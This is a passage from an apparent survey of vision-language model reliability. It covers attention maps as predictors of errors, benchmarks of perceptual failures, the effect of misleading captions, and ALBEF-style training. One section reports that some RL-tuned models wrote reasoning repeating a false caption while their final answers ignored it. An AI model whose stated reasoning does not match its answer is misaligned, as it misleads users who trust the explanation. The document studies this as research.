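| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's probability for its own answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Self-consistency | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The probe's lead shrinks on other tasks. Across four benchmarks and three models, the probe beat the model's own probability in 7 of 12 comparisons. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, the probe scored 0.795 and the model's own probability scored 0.892. A probe also shows only that the hidden state contains information about correctness, which the model may not use when it writes the answer.

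Mann and colleagues use the term "symbolic detachment" to explain why the shape of an attention map fails to predict whether the answer is right. In LLaVA, the entropy of the map drops by about 2.5 at layer 2, stays nearly constant for some 28 layers and rises again at the end. The visual tokens' vectors also change little through the middle layers. On this account, the model fixes its attention early and forms its answer many layers later, mostly through feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. In one example, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters on three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

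The account has gaps. PaliGemma does not show the pattern, yet its map shape predicts correctness no better than LLaVA's, so detachment cannot be the general reason for the poor prediction. Attention can also shift while its entropy stays constant, as when a compact focus moves from the plate to the cup. And the model can use visual tokens that are no longer changing. In the earlier blocking experiments on LLaVA models, information about objects moved from the visual tokens to the question's words in the middle layers.

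The tests that remove parts of the network are small. To find out which neurons (single entries of the hidden state) matter, Mann and colleagues disabled five that the probe relied on in LLaVA's last layer and tested the model on 200 questions. Overall accuracy fell from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent, a net loss of four correct answers. Accuracy on questions that ask what an object is fell from 100 to 91.7 per cent, which could be one error in 12 questions or two in 24. Disabling five random neurons changed nothing.

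In PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, disabling about half the entries of one layer lowered accuracy by at most one point, though the test used only 100 questions per model. Mann and colleagues conclude from this that LLaVA depends on a few late neurons, while the other two models spread the information widely. One caption in the paper gives a mean accuracy drop of 30.1 per cent from disabling single neurons, but the text gives a drop of at most half a point. All three models are small and open, and Mann and colleagues say that larger ones may behave differently.

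*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, June 2026) is another write-up of the May paper's study, so its near-identical main results add no independent support. It reports the same correlation of 0.001 on 3,090 items, with the same interval, and the same losses from masking. The May paper's seven authors are all among the June paper's nine, and both papers link to the same code repository. A few secondary figures differ. With one feed-forward block of Qwen2-VL switched off, accuracy is 60 per cent in May and 65 in June, although both papers give the gain over the baseline as 5 points. The June paper also lists identical probe scores for POPE and an open-ended benchmark, to three decimals in all three models, whereas the May paper gives PaliGemma different scores for the two.

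### How much attention goes to the image

Other work from May 2026 found that attention does predict errors. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, had LLaVA-1.5-7B caption 500 photographs and examined about 3,000 words that name objects. For each word, they computed the average score before the softmax over all H heads and all visual tokens in the set $\mathcal I$:

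$$h(x)=\frac{1}{H\,|\mathcal I|}\sum_{m=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in\mathcal I}\frac{q_m(x)\cdot k_m(j)}{\sqrt{d_m}}$$

Here $x$ is the hidden state from which the model computes the queries $q_m$, and $d_m$ is the number of entries in each query. When the words were sorted by this score into nine groups of equal size, about 28 per cent of the words in the lowest group named an object that was not in the photograph, compared with about 9 to 12 per cent in the better-attended groups.

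This measure covers the image as a whole, so it cannot show whether attention fell on the right object. Jana and colleagues note that attention to the image weakens as a caption gets longer and that this is when grounding fails, but they did not compare words at the same position. Low attention and invented objects might therefore both be more common late in a caption, without one causing the other.

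Their method, BRACS, goes further and changes the score. When it falls below a threshold $\tau$, the method makes the smallest change $\theta$ to the hidden state that restores it. Because each query is a linear function of $x$, the score is too, and moving $x$ by $\theta$ changes the score by $g\cdot\theta$, where $g$ is its gradient. The shortest $\theta$ that closes the gap points along $g$:

$$\theta=\frac{\tau-h(x)}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g$$

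With the most likely word chosen at each step, this cut the proportion of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object from 47.8 to 40.0 per cent. The captions mentioned 77.3 per cent of the objects that were present, down from 78.9. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the proportion of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 46.6 to 40.8 per cent. A rival method that suppresses some attention heads lowered it to 31.0 per cent, but its captions missed more of the objects that were present. The improvement from changing the hidden state suggests that the score is more than a symptom of these errors. It does not prove that attention is the cause, because that change also alters the word's keys and values, which later words draw on.

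Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, dispute that the total is the right quantity. They asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. It wrongly answered "yes", and attention to the image was highest at the very layer that produced the answer. They propose measuring how rough the map is. For each head, they lay the weights out as a grid $A^{(h)}$ and apply the Laplacian $\mathcal K$, which subtracts a patch's weight from those of its neighbours. The energy of a layer is the average size of the result:

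$$E=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\lVert \mathcal K * A^{(h)}\big\rVert$$

With the common version of $\mathcal K$, which adds up a patch's four neighbours and subtracts four times the patch itself, a single patch with weight 0.1 on an empty background gives an energy of 0.45. The same total weight spread over 2 × 2 patches gives 0.12. Isolated bright patches, such as visual sinks, therefore raise the energy most.

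Cao and colleagues decoded a layer's hidden state as if it were the last layer's, to see which answer it would give. In the cricket-bat example, the wrong answer began to rise at the layer with the highest energy, and the correct answer briefly led at the layer with the lowest. On a set of questions that the model got wrong, the lowest-energy layer gave the right answer 43 per cent of the time, compared with 7.7 per cent for the layer with the most attention to the image.

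These percentages come only from wrong answers, so they do not show that roughness separates wrong answers from right ones. The questions are yes-or-no, so reversing every answer in such a set would make them all right. The comparison does not measure how often the lowest-energy layer would overturn a right answer, which is what matters. Cao and colleagues also built a decoding method that weakens the preferences of the highest-energy layer, but its main experiments leave out the lowest-energy layer.

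The four studies differ in what they measured and in what they compared.

| Study | Quantity | Task and models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether evidence patches outrank others | Questions with marked evidence, several model families | Patches, within right and wrong answers |
| Mann and colleagues | Compactness of the map | Presence, counting and spatial questions, three small models | Right and wrong answers |
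| Jana and colleagues | Average score over the whole image | Object words in captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Words for present and absent objects |
| Cao and colleagues | Roughness of the map at each layer | Yes-or-no questions, including LLaVA-1.5 | Layers, within wrong answers |

This reading resolves most of the apparent conflict. Mann and colleagues rescaled each map to sum to one, which removes the total attention on the image, the quantity Jana and colleagues found predictive. The energy mixes that total with how the attention is distributed, because doubling all the weights on the image doubles the energy. The tasks also differ. A yes-or-no answer comes straight after the question, while a caption can run for a hundred words and drift away from the image. Nobody has yet measured location, compactness, total and roughness on the same answers from the same model.

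### Attention that no longer affects the answer

An attention map can also be accurate at a layer where the image has little further influence. In *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed the visual contribution to the hidden state one layer at a time, scaled every removal to the same strength, and measured how much the final output changed. They tested six models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on yes-or-no claims such as "the bus is yellow".

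The effect peaked in the earlier layers and then fell. The boundary is the earliest layer after the peak at which both the average over three layers and the 75th percentile of the remaining layers are below a tenth of the peak. It was set for each model on 48 questions and tested on 72 others, where the effect before the boundary was 13.8 to 26.1 times as large as after it. A large ratio partly follows from how the boundary is defined, but the test shows that the boundary carries over to new questions.

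Zhou and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers and found that the preference for "yes" or "no" could keep developing after the boundary, so the drop did not simply mean that the model had already settled on an answer. In one of their examples, attention stays on a bowl at late layers, even though changing the visual information at those layers has almost no effect. The example comes from a single photograph in two models, and they say that it doesn't show how common this is.

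Comparing their boundaries with the layers in which Liu and colleagues found attention most accurate suggests that it may be common.

| Model | Layers in total | Boundary | Layers with the most accurate attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 12 | 14, 15, 17, 19 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 40 | 13 | 13 to 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 16 | 18, 22, 24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64 | 40 | 49 to 53, 55, 56 |

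In all four models, the most accurate layers lie at or after the boundary. This would help explain how a model can attend to the right patches and still answer wrongly. The match is only suggestive, because the two groups used different questions and may number layers differently. The boundary also comes from one kind of edit. The heads that Schaumlöffel and colleagues found influential for naming and locating objects lie on both sides of it, in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA. Zhou and colleagues tested no cutoff other than a tenth, and they say a smooth decline would also satisfy their rule.

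They also compared attention to the queried object between right and wrong answers, using 300 examples for each of four models. They found no stable rule in the maps for deciding when to correct an answer, so they left attention out of their correction method.

### A map built from answers

*AnswerMap* (2026) replaces attention with the model's own answers. The method cuts the image into K horizontal and K vertical strips, shows each strip to the model alone, and asks whether the thing in question is in it. From the scores for "yes" and "no", it computes a probability for each strip. The value of a cell is the product of the probabilities for its row and column:

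$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

Suppose a photograph is cut into two rows and two columns, with the red cup in the top left. If the rows score 0.9 and 0.1 and the columns score 0.8 and 0.1, the top-left cell gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the others get at most 0.09. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 when covering one cell at a time. The method needs only the probabilities of the first answer word, so it also works on closed models such as GPT-6-sol.

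The tests use Qwen3-VL-4B as the main model. In one test, the model points at an object, and the score is the chance that the map ranks the cell the model chose above a random one. AnswerMap scored 0.824, while attention from the best layer scored 0.380, which is below chance. The paper's explanation is visual sinks. However, attention scored 0.634 in the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. None of the tests used attention from selected heads, which had located objects well in LLaVA.

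The other test greys out the eight highest-scoring cells of an 8 × 8 grid, an eighth of the image, and counts how many correct answers change. It includes the random control that the May study lacked.

| Region removed | Answers changed, text in photographs (%) | Answers changed, objects and relations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
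| Random cells | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Attention identified regions that mattered for reading text, but did no better than chance for objects and relations. In three other models, AnswerMap outperformed covering cells one by one by at most 0.8 points, and its main benefit there is that it needs fewer queries.

Multiplying the row and column results can make the map highlight empty areas. If one cup is in the top left and another in the bottom right, the model answers "yes" for both rows and both columns, so the two empty corners light up as well. The map also shows where the model recognises something in an isolated strip, which may differ from what it used when it answered from the whole photograph.

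The map was a better check on answers than the attention shapes Mann and colleagues tested, though the two tests used different models. On the full POPE benchmark, Qwen3-VL-4B answered "yes" 4,006 times, 223 of them wrongly. The highest value in the map separated the right "yes" answers from the wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.833. Showing the model a close-up of the region the map picked out raised its accuracy on 500 questions about text in photographs from 91.6 to 92.4 per cent. The close-up corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers, while a close-up of a random region corrected 38 per cent.

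## Which failures make answers unreliable

The shape of an attention map is a poor guide to whether an answer is right, partly because answers can go wrong in several ways. To answer "What colour is the cup?" about the photograph of the red cup next to the blue plate, a model has to find the cup, read its colour, keep that colour associated with the cup and give it as the answer. It can fail at any of these steps, and text in the prompt can also interfere.

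| What goes wrong | What happens in the example | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses the region | The cup hardly influences the answer, so the model guesses a common colour | White |
| It uses the wrong region | The model reads the colour of the plate | Blue |
| It attaches the wrong attribute | The model uses the cup's region but gives it the plate's colour | Blue |
| It answers from expectation | The model's activity contains "red", but the language model expects white cups | White |
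| It follows misleading text | The prompt mentions a green cup, and the model repeats the colour | Green |

Different failures can produce the same wrong answer, so the answer alone does not identify the cause. The remedy depends on the cause. A close-up of the cup might help a model that missed it, but not one that detected the red and still answers "white". Gideoni and colleagues found that models do worse on such tests when their image and text representations overlap less, but this does not identify which step failed either. People can also deliberately alter an image so that a model misreads it.

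### Missing the region

*SPD-Faith Bench* tests this with 3,000 pairs of photographs that have one to five differences, each an object that has changed colour, disappeared or moved. GPT-4o planned the edits, an image-editing model carried them out and people checked the results. The model under test has to describe the differences. General knowledge is little help, because knowing what a typical street or kitchen looks like doesn't reveal what was edited.

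On pairs with two to five differences, models rarely invented a missing object but often overlooked one.

| Model | Reported removals that were real (%) | Real removals that the model reported (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 95.4 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 32.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.1 | 23.8 |

The models may have detected some of the removals they didn't report but described them as moves. Only 67.8 per cent of the moves that GPT-4o reported were real. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 89.3 per cent, so this explanation is weaker for that model.

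The benchmark offers two ways to detect a missed region. The first is to check the attention map, which shows almost no weight on the edited area in cases the paper calls perceptual blindness. In Qwen2.5-VL, attention to the image was already low in the early layers and kept falling as the model wrote out its reasoning. The second way is to ask whether the two photographs are the same and, separately, whether they are different, since a model that answers "yes" to both has contradicted itself.

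On pairs with a single difference, the contradiction rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 16.5 per cent on easy pairs to 37.5 per cent on hard ones, and GPT-4o's rose from 5.0 to 22.8 per cent. The paper concludes that models guess when they cannot make out the difference. But in seven of the nine open models the rate fell as the pairs got harder, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it fell from 23.0 to 12.2 per cent. This is probably because a model that misses the edit altogether treats the photographs as identical both times, so its answers can be consistent even though it has not seen the difference.

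This failure is hard to notice because most of what the model reports is true. Someone who asks for the differences between two inspection photographs gets a list of real changes, with no sign that others are missing.

### Using the wrong region

If a model mistakes the plate for the cup, a chat assistant gives a wrong word and a robot reaches for the wrong object. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements instead of text. They translated the English instructions in LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, into nine other languages. This changed the words the model had to match to the scene but kept the scene and the meaning the same.

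The table shows how often one of the two models, OpenVLA-OFT, completed its tasks.

| Task group | What varies between tasks | English (%) | Nine other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | The layout | 97.6 | 49.2 to 64.0 |
| Object | The objects | 98.4 | 73.2 to 97.8 |
| Goal | Only the goal | 97.9 | 6.4 to 15.2 |
| Long | All of these | 94.5 | 65.0 to 84.4 |

Scores collapsed on the goal tasks, while on the object tasks they hardly fell in French or Spanish. In the goal tasks the scene looks the same whatever the instruction is, so only the words identify the target. In the object tasks the scene probably reveals much of the task, so a model can succeed while barely using the words. As in the dog-and-grass example, a high score does not show that a model has matched words to regions. The other model, π0.5, fell from an average of 96.9 per cent in English to between 55.4 and 61.2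 per cent in the other languages.

Dong and colleagues sorted 100 of the robots' failures by the first movement that went irrecoverably wrong. In 53 of them it was the movement towards the target, and in 18 it was the grasp. They conclude that the models mostly fail to identify the right object or place. That is plausible, but moving to the target comes first in a task, so any confusion about the instruction would tend to appear at that stage. The categories also don't record which object the robot approached.

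They detect the moments when words matter by measuring how strongly each movement depends on the text. For step t,

$$r_t=\frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}}+\epsilon}$$

where $g_t^{\text{lang}}$ is the average size of the gradient of the movement with respect to the language tokens, $g_t^{\text{vis}}$ is the same for the visual tokens, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When $r_t$ is large, a small change in the words would alter the movement more than a small change in the image. The steps with a high ratio were also the steps at which the model's activity differed most between English and translated instructions.

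Dong and colleagues then moved the hidden state at the high-ratio steps towards similar states that they had recorded under English instructions. With Chinese instructions, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 51.7 to 68.8 per cent. The experiment only weakly supports their claim that robustness to language depends on individual steps. Making the same change at every step gave 66.7 per cent, and across all languages and both models, changing only the high-ratio steps gained at most 2.1 points over changing them all.

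Their training experiment is better evidence. When they fine-tuned the model on Chinese instructions using only the half of the steps that depended most on language, it reached 85.5 per cent, close to the 86.8 per cent it reached with all the steps. With a random half of the steps, it reached 44.9 per cent.

All of this happened in simulation. On a real robot, a mistaken movement could change the scene, and each later step would then start from that changed scene.

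### Attaching the wrong attribute or relation

A model can use the right regions and still mix up which properties belong to which objects. Researchers first measured this in models that score captions. Winoground, a test that Thrush and colleagues published in 2022, gives a model two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, as in "a red cup next to a blue plate" and "a blue cup next to a red plate". A model that only detects a cup, a plate, red and blue cannot tell the two captions apart.

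Its strictest measure, the group score, requires the model to choose the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image i and caption j, and the true pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), the model passes only if

$$\min(s_{11},s_{22})>\max(s_{12},s_{21})$$

Random scores pass one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores put both true pairs on top. A model can easily do worse. One that scores the same caption slightly higher whatever the image shows will pick that caption both times and fail. A model whose score is a number for the image plus a number for the caption can never pass.

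Low scores on such tests earned CLIP and similar models a reputation for treating a caption as an unordered bag of words. Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, asked whether the encoders fail to capture which property belongs to which object, or whether that information is lost when one image vector is compared with one text vector. Their test uses rendered scenes of simple objects, with 1,000 examples each for colour, size, material and quantity. Each example has two scenes that differ only in which object has which property.

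They left the encoders frozen and changed only the comparison, a procedure they call structure-guided inference. It cuts the image into many overlapping crops and splits the caption into phrases, such as "red cup" and "blue plate", while also keeping the full caption. The encoders turn every crop and every phrase into a vector. For each phrase the procedure keeps the most similar crop, and then it averages over the M text pieces:

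$$\mathrm{Sim}(I,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i\ \cos(v_i,l_j)$$

where $v_i$ is the vector of crop i and $l_j$ that of phrase j. This resembles FILIP's score, with crops and phrases in place of patches and words.

| Model | One vector per image, average | Crops, average | Crops, colour | Crops, material | Crops, size | Crops, quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.4 | 24.9 | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
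| Perception Encoder, large | 3.8 | 52.9 | 97.4 | 92.1 | 6.7 | 15.5 |
| SigLIP 2, large | 4.8 | 56.4 | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The figures are group scores in per cent, for which random scoring would give about 16.7. With crops, all three models match colours to objects well, and the two newer ones also match materials. Scores for size and quantity stay near or below chance. Size is relative, and a tight crop of one object removes anything to compare it with, which probably explains part of the failure on size.

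However, the procedure does some of the binding itself. A crop that shows only the cup contains only one colour, so the encoder doesn't have to separate the cup's red from the plate's blue. The gain shows that the encoders can link a colour to an object that appears alone, but not that the vectors for the whole photograph preserve this link.

Miranda and colleagues addressed that question more directly in another experiment. They again froze the encoders and trained a small transformer, with 13.3 million parameters, to compare the patch vectors of the whole image with the word vectors of the caption.

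| What they trained | CLIP | Perception Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| The whole model, still comparing two single vectors | 1.9 | 9.8 |
| The small transformer, given only the two single vectors | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| The small transformer, given all patch and word vectors | 15.1 | 30.0 |

These are the best results from two training sets. Access to the patches made the difference, which indicates that the patch vectors keep some of the binding that is lost when the model pools them into one. The recovery is far from complete. CLIP's 15.1 is slightly below what random scoring would give, so only Perception Encoder's 30.0 is clear evidence of correct binding. The rest of the binding may be missing from the patch vectors, or the small transformer may not have learned to recover it.

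Miranda and colleagues also tested five versions of CLIP trained to bind better, with deliberately confusing captions or region-level losses. On SugarCrepe, a benchmark with natural photographs, all five scored between 80.6 and 85.1, compared with CLIP's 73.0. On the rendered scenes, they scored between 1.2 and 1.8. These models still compare a single image vector with a single caption vector, and part of their gain on photographs seems to come from regularities that the rendered scenes lack.

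Models that write answers receive the grid of patch vectors, so they avoid this loss, but they still misattach attributes. *SPD-Faith Bench* uses the term "perception-reasoning dissociation" for cases where a model attends to the right region but gives the wrong attribute. As further evidence, it reports that GLM-4.5V detected a difference in 92.5 per cent of the pairs, but its written reasoning scored only 58.3 for agreement with the actual differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.7 and 40.4 on the same measures.

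The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because detecting at least one of several edits is much easier than describing them all, so the gap includes edits the model never detected. The attention maps separate the two failures, but the paper shows only examples and does not count how often each failure occurs.

A reader can easily miss a wrong attribute. If a photograph shows a red cup next to a blue plate, every word in the answer "a blue cup next to a red plate" matches something in the image, and the reader finds the error only by checking which color goes with which object. The corresponding automatic test swaps the colors in a caption and checks whether the model detects the change.

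### Answering from expectation

A model can also register what the image shows and then answer with what is usually true. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this with altered images of familiar things, including dogs with five legs, an Adidas logo with four stripes, flags with an extra star and chessboards with a missing piece. They asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

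Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the 1,392 altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05 per cent, and they gave the expected but wrong answer 75.70 per cent of the time. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12 per cent. People who saw the same altered animals for two seconds counted correctly 93.75 per cent of the time, so the extra legs were easy to see.

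These numbers alone don't show that the models saw the change. One piece of evidence that a model did comes from showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B an Audi logo with five circles instead of four. The answer's attention in the last layer fell strongly on all five circles, but the model answered "4". Vo and colleagues show similar attention maps for flags and three-legged animals, but these are examples from one small model.

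Their stronger evidence comes from probes trained on LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals. As a control, they repeated the test with pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which have no usual number for a model to default to.

| What gave the answer | Animals, 4 or 5 legs (%) | Rectangles, 4 or 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3 | 99.4 |
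| Probe after the connector | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The information about the fifth leg reaches the last layer almost intact, but the model answered "4" for 99.4 per cent of the five-legged animals. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected. But the model also got only 65.5 per cent right on the rectangles, where it had no expectation to override and guessing gives 50 per cent. Much of its trouble is therefore that it cannot turn the information into a count. The probe may also have had an easier task than counting legs, because an image generator had added the fifth leg in a separate editing step and the probe could have picked up traces of the editing.

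Other experiments show what triggers the expected answer. Removing the background, so that the altered part appeared without its familiar setting, raised average accuracy from 17.05 to 38.14 per cent. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture lowered it by 4.49 points. Both effects fit the idea that recognising a familiar thing prompts the familiar answer. Tripling the image's width and height raised accuracy only from 15.4 to 18.3 per cent. Among open models from the same family, the larger one gave the expected answer more often (67.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 52.6 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version).

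Some of these errors do not come from memory. Vo and colleagues also drew grids in which the number of dots per cell follows a regular pattern, then broke the pattern in one cell. The models counted that cell correctly 22.4 per cent of the time, and 56 per cent of the wrong answers were the number that would have fit the pattern. No model could have learned these grids from the internet. The models may have inferred the number from the pattern, or they may have read a neighbouring cell, which would make this a wrong-region failure.

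Repeating the question does not detect this problem, because the model's expectation is the same every time and produces consistent errors. Mann and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers was a good sign that an answer about the presence of an object was right. But when Vo and colleagues ran o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet five times on the altered pictures, the most frequent answer made up 92.8 per cent of the replies, while average accuracy was 17.9 per cent. The models' average stated confidence was 91.3 per cent.

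Instructions do not help much either. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and rely only on the image raised accuracy by 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the animals rose from 9.5 to 60.8 per cent after it saw two labelled examples and an explicit hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs, but a user who could give that hint would already know the answer. With the same help, o4-mini reached only 8.3 per cent.

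Small models trained to point at each item did far better at counting legs. Moondream, with 2 billion parameters, scored 74.4 per cent on legs but 0 on the grids, so pointing does not solve counting in general.

A model that relies on what is typical instead of what the image shows will be right about ordinary products and intact machines, but wrong when a logo is counterfeit or a part is missing, which is when people most need it to read the picture.

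### Following misleading text

The expected answer can also come from the prompt. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions about counting and spatial relations. All five were built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and tuned with reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding a model for correct answers after it has written out its reasoning.

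Adding false text lowered accuracy substantially in two tests, although some models lost less accuracy than others. In one test, a false caption came before the question, such as a statement that the image contains five chairs when it contains three. In the other, the model had to continue from a prewritten opening to its own reasoning that contained the same false claim.

Two controls show that the content of the text lowered accuracy, not its presence. The uninformative caption "This is an image" left accuracy almost unchanged, and a correct caption raised it well above normal. Warning the model that the caption might be wrong restored some of the accuracy lost to a false caption, but lowered accuracy when the caption was true. A model that checked the caption against the image would not need the warning.

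Uncertainty alone did not explain the models' errors. When Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure" to every question, the five models chose it in 0.3 to 9.9 per cent of cases with a false caption, and accuracy fell slightly. In two of the models, a false opening to the reasoning pushed the probability of the correct option close to zero.

One can detect the failure by asking the question with and without the accompanying text and comparing the answers. Predicting it from the model's normal behaviour is harder. Zhao and colleagues tested whether confidence on the plain question predicted which correct answers would stay correct with a false caption. The spread of probability over the answer options gave an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. The probability of the correct option did slightly better, between 0.64 and 0.73, but computing it requires knowing the right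 answer.

Reading the model's reasoning is not a reliable check either. Another language model judged whether each written conclusion matched the final answer. The reasoning most often failed to match the answer in the models that best resisted the false text. Their reasoning repeated the false claim, but their answers ignored it, so a user who trusted the explanation would believe the false claim even though the answer was right.

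Training can reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues added true or false captions and reasoning openings to 40 per cent of a model's training examples. They included true ones so that the model would not learn to disregard all added text. After training, its accuracy with false captions was close to normal, but it improved less when the false claim was in its own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models treat a caption as side information but are strongly conditioned to continue a line of reasoning once it has started.

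In ordinary use, images nearly always come with text, such as a caption, a file name or a question with a built-in assumption. If the cup in a photograph isn't green, the question "Why is the cup green?" contains a false claim about the image, as the captions in this experiment do.

### Which failures have shrunk

The newest models in these tests date from 2025 and early 2026, so later models may do better. In the models tested, resistance to misleading text has improved most clearly. Zhao and colleagues also tested o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four lost less accuracy than the open models, and their reasoning agreed with their answers much more often. A warning often restored their accuracy to near normal. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust on every dataset.

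The closed models still made mistakes when image and text conflicted. One reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to fit a false caption, and the two Gemini models sometimes pointed out a conflict and then answered according to the text. The closed and open models were not tested in quite the same way. Outsiders cannot write the opening of a closed model's reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues instructed these models to begin with the false statement. They also left out cases in which a closed model gave no answer.

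GPT-5 averaged 30.7 per cent on the altered pictures across the seven groups of tasks, compared with 20.3 per cent for o4-mini, the best of the original five models. Most of the gain came from chess.

| Task | o4-mini (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs of altered animals | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Altered logos | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| Altered flags | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| Chess pieces | 44.1 | 84.7 |
| Optical illusions (guessing gives 50) | 51.3 | 48.5 |

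The table leaves out game boards and patterned grids. Vo and colleagues report the same score on both tasks for GPT-5, and they do the same for Grok 4, so one of the columns may be a copying error. Grok 4 averaged 17.7 per cent. GPT-5 gave the expected wrong answer 57.4 per cent of the time, compared with 73.7 per cent for o4-mini.

Models can also notice that two images differ without reporting what changed. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Qwen2.5-VL-72B noticed a difference in 44.4 per cent of the photograph pairs and its successor Qwen3-VL-235B in 90.1 per cent, but the share of removed objects they reported rose only from 32.9 to 35.5 per cent. Binding in caption-scoring models has hardly improved when they compare single vectors (the large SigLIP 2 scores 4.8 and CLIP 1.4), although newer encoders gain much more from crops.

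If models could diagnose such errors, a user could ask one to check an answer. *MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can, using 1,997 questions about images, each with a written chain of reasoning into which GPT-5 had inserted a single error. The model had to classify the error as misreading the image, misusing outside knowledge, misunderstanding the question or making a logical mistake.

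| Who classified the error | Correct when told that there is an error (%) | Correct when "no error" is also an option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3 | 58.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.0 | 55.2 |
| Human experts | 76.2 to 89.5 | not reported |

Random choice scored 23.5 per cent when the model was told that there was an error. The test puts all misreadings of the image in one category, so a correct diagnosis would not show whether the model had missed the cup, looked at the plate or mixed up their colours. Every chain in the test contains an error, so the scores do not show how often a model would find fault with correct reasoning.

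## Training in stages and training with region labels

When a model gives the plate's colour instead of the cup's, one possible cause is that it learned to match words to regions only as a by-product of writing captions and answers. Developers have tried to improve the match by splitting training into stages, so that the model learns a rough correspondence between images and text before a finer one. They have also added labels that tie words to regions, so that a wrong match raises the loss. Some recent methods do both, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes.

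### Aligning before fusing

The phrase "align before fuse" comes from ALBEF, a model from Salesforce. Many earlier models fed image features and word vectors from separate networks straight into one transformer. Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) argued in *Align before Fuse* that such a transformer struggles to relate the two because they lie in different spaces. They therefore applied a contrastive loss like CLIP's to the image and text features before the model combines them.

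ALBEF has an image encoder with 12 layers, a text encoder with 6, and a multimodal encoder with 6 more, in which the words draw on the image patches through attention. Its loss is a sum of three terms:

$$L=L_{\text{itc}}+L_{\text{mlm}}+L_{\text{itm}}$$

The contrastive term $L_{\text{itc}}$ applies to the outputs of the two separate encoders. For $L_{\text{mlm}}$, the multimodal encoder predicts hidden caption words from the image and the remaining words. For $L_{\text{itm}}$, it predicts whether an image and a caption belong together. Training also uses the contrastive scores to make this last task harder, by choosing wrong captions that resemble the right one. For the photograph of the red cup, "a red cup on a shelf" is a more useful wrong caption than "two dogs running".

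All three loss terms apply from the first training step, so the model learns to align and fuse at the same time. The "before" in ALBEF (Align Before Fuse) refers to the order of the layers.

Li and colleagues also wanted to limit the damage from noisy captions. They kept a second copy of the model, a teacher, and updated it slowly:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow 0.995\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+0.005\,\theta$$

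Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model in training. The teacher's predictions serve as extra targets. For a hidden word, the loss becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{mlm}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),\qquad \alpha=0.4$$

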